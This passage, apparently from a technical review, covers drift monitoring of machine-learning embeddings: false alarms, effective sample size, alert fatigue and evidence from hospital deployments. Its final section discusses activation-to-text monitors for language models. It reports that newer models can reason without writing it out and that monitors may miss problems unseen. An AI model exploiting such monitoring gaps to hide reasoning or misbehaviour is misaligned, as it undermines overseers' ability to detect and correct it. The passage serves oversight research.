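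An operator with a drift monitor on the first of these layers would have received a near-maximum score for a shift that was harmless to this classifier. Running the same monitor on a later layer is a simple way to check for such false alarms. However, the result applies only to this classifier's output. Algren and colleagues want to use the embeddings for many other analyses, some of which might depend on the difference this classifier discards. They say the remaining mismatch needs further investigation.

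The original source and target also barely overlapped in the 128-dimensional space, so giving some source jets more weight could not have reproduced the target. Even when reweighting is possible, it wastes data. If s is the weight on each sample, N samples are worth only N/ρ, where

ρ = E[s²] / E[s]²

In the glasses example, the weights are 3 and 7/9, so ρ is about 1.44 and 1,000 photos have an effective sample size of about 690. If a Gaussian's mean moves by two standard deviations, ρ is about 55 and 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of 18. An investigator who tests an explanation by reweighting should calculate ρ first.

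A real shift can also be unimportant when the data have named columns. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients are likely to be hospitalised. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitor detected a shift in one input, a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The paper warns that the same change in a more important input could have affected the predictions, which implies that this test had little influence on them. Clalit could at least see immediately which input had changed, whereas an alarm from an embedding monitor would not have identified the blood test.

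When an encoder changes, developers can sometimes monitor a named output instead of the embedding. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* (2025) compares how much the measured cross-sectional area of the spinal cord varies under different versions of a model. If the change is too large, the developers go back to the data or the training. This measurement matters to the people who use the model, and they can understand an alarm without further explanation. But the monitor will miss any change that doesn't affect the measurement.

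### False alarms and alert fatigue

Even harmless shifts take time to investigate, and some alarms involve no shift at all. Suppose a monitor runs one independent test a day with a 5% false-alarm rate. Over 30 days with no shift, it has a 79% chance of raising at least one alarm. Dividing the significance threshold by 30 lowers this to about 5%, but the monitor will miss more of the weaker shifts.

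*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found this trade-off in simulations of 30-day monitoring. The population stability index, a common drift score, produced frequent false alarms when a batch had fewer than about 200 samples. The design platform received about 17,000 queries a day, so it would not have had this problem. With batches that large, an operator is more likely to get alarms about real changes that are too small to matter.

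The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports that badly calibrated monitors produce many alarms with little guidance on what they mean. People then trust the alarms less, and some teams ignore the monitors or turn them off.

Practitioners describe similar problems. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning, 70% of whom had run into problems with deployed systems. Respondents reported that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. They wanted, among other improvements, recommendations for how to fix a problem. Naveed and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of 13 practitioners, in which interviewees complained of unreliable drift detection and wanted meaningful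 alerts that didn't overload them.

These studies are good evidence that people want more than a drift score. They are weaker evidence about how common the problems are, since the survey's respondents came from social media and a paid online panel, and about half had three years' experience or less. The questions were about monitoring in general, so the answers don't show how people cope with embedding monitors.

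### What records from deployed systems can show

Few monitoring tools have been properly tested in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. Of these 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 included a test on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine included an evaluation in a live system. The review excluded approaches that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so the shortage of evidence isn't due to counting academic prototypes.

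Hospitals could be one source of better records. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that runs imaging models at six hospitals and logs clinicians' feedback along with the model version. At the Montreal Heart Institute, a model that estimates how well the heart pumps at first ran without clinicians seeing its results. Researchers could use logs like these to check whether clinicians disagree with a model more often after an update, but not whether someone has correctly explained a shift in its embeddings.

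Other hospital work is at an earlier stage. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each hospital, so that a problem at one site isn't hidden by the overall average. Its test used real breast-cancer images but simulated the hospitals' monitoring.

Records from deployed systems can show how often people use a tool, what it costs and how many alarms lead nowhere. They are much less useful for judging whether an explanation was correct, because a fix can work even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose an operator is told that the photos contain "more older people", retrains the model on recent data, and sees accuracy recover. The recent data also contain more people with glasses, so retraining would have helped even if glasses were the real cause. Checking the explanation requires separate evidence, such as the pipeline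 change at the design platform.

None of these studies measured whether people make better decisions when they see an explanation of a shift as well as a drift score. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) proposed using experts' knowledge of likely causes to interpret drift, but did not test whether this helps engineers, leaving that to future surveys and interviews. Surveys and interviews would show whether engineers like the explanations, but not whether they act on them correctly. A proper experiment would also need to show some people a plausible but wrong explanation, since this could well lead to worse decisions than the score alone.

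### Monitors that turn activations into text

Some monitors of deployed language models already produce sentences. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for turning activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but he says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One reason to monitor activations is that a model's writing may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An activation monitor might catch a problem that never appears in the text.

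Compute limits how many activations such a monitor can describe. A natural language autoencoder, for example, generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing one activation per token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. A production monitor would have to describe only a small sample of activations or use a method that needs less compute to choose which ones to describe.

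Catching misbehaviour in a single conversation is also a different task from explaining a shift. To explain a shift, Anthropic could count how often each subject comes up in the monitor's texts before and after a model update. But if mentions of deception rose, the updated model might be deceiving people more often, or the verbalizer might be describing the new model's activations less accurately. Running the verbalizer on a model retrained on harmless data would help distinguish these two explanations.

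The monitor's false alarms are also easier to notice than its misses. A person can read a flagged conversation and look for other evidence, though reasoning that the model never wrote down may be impossible to confirm this way. When the monitor misses a conversation it should have flagged, usually nothing prompts anyone to read it. To estimate how often this happens, researchers need test conversations in which they already know what the monitor should find.
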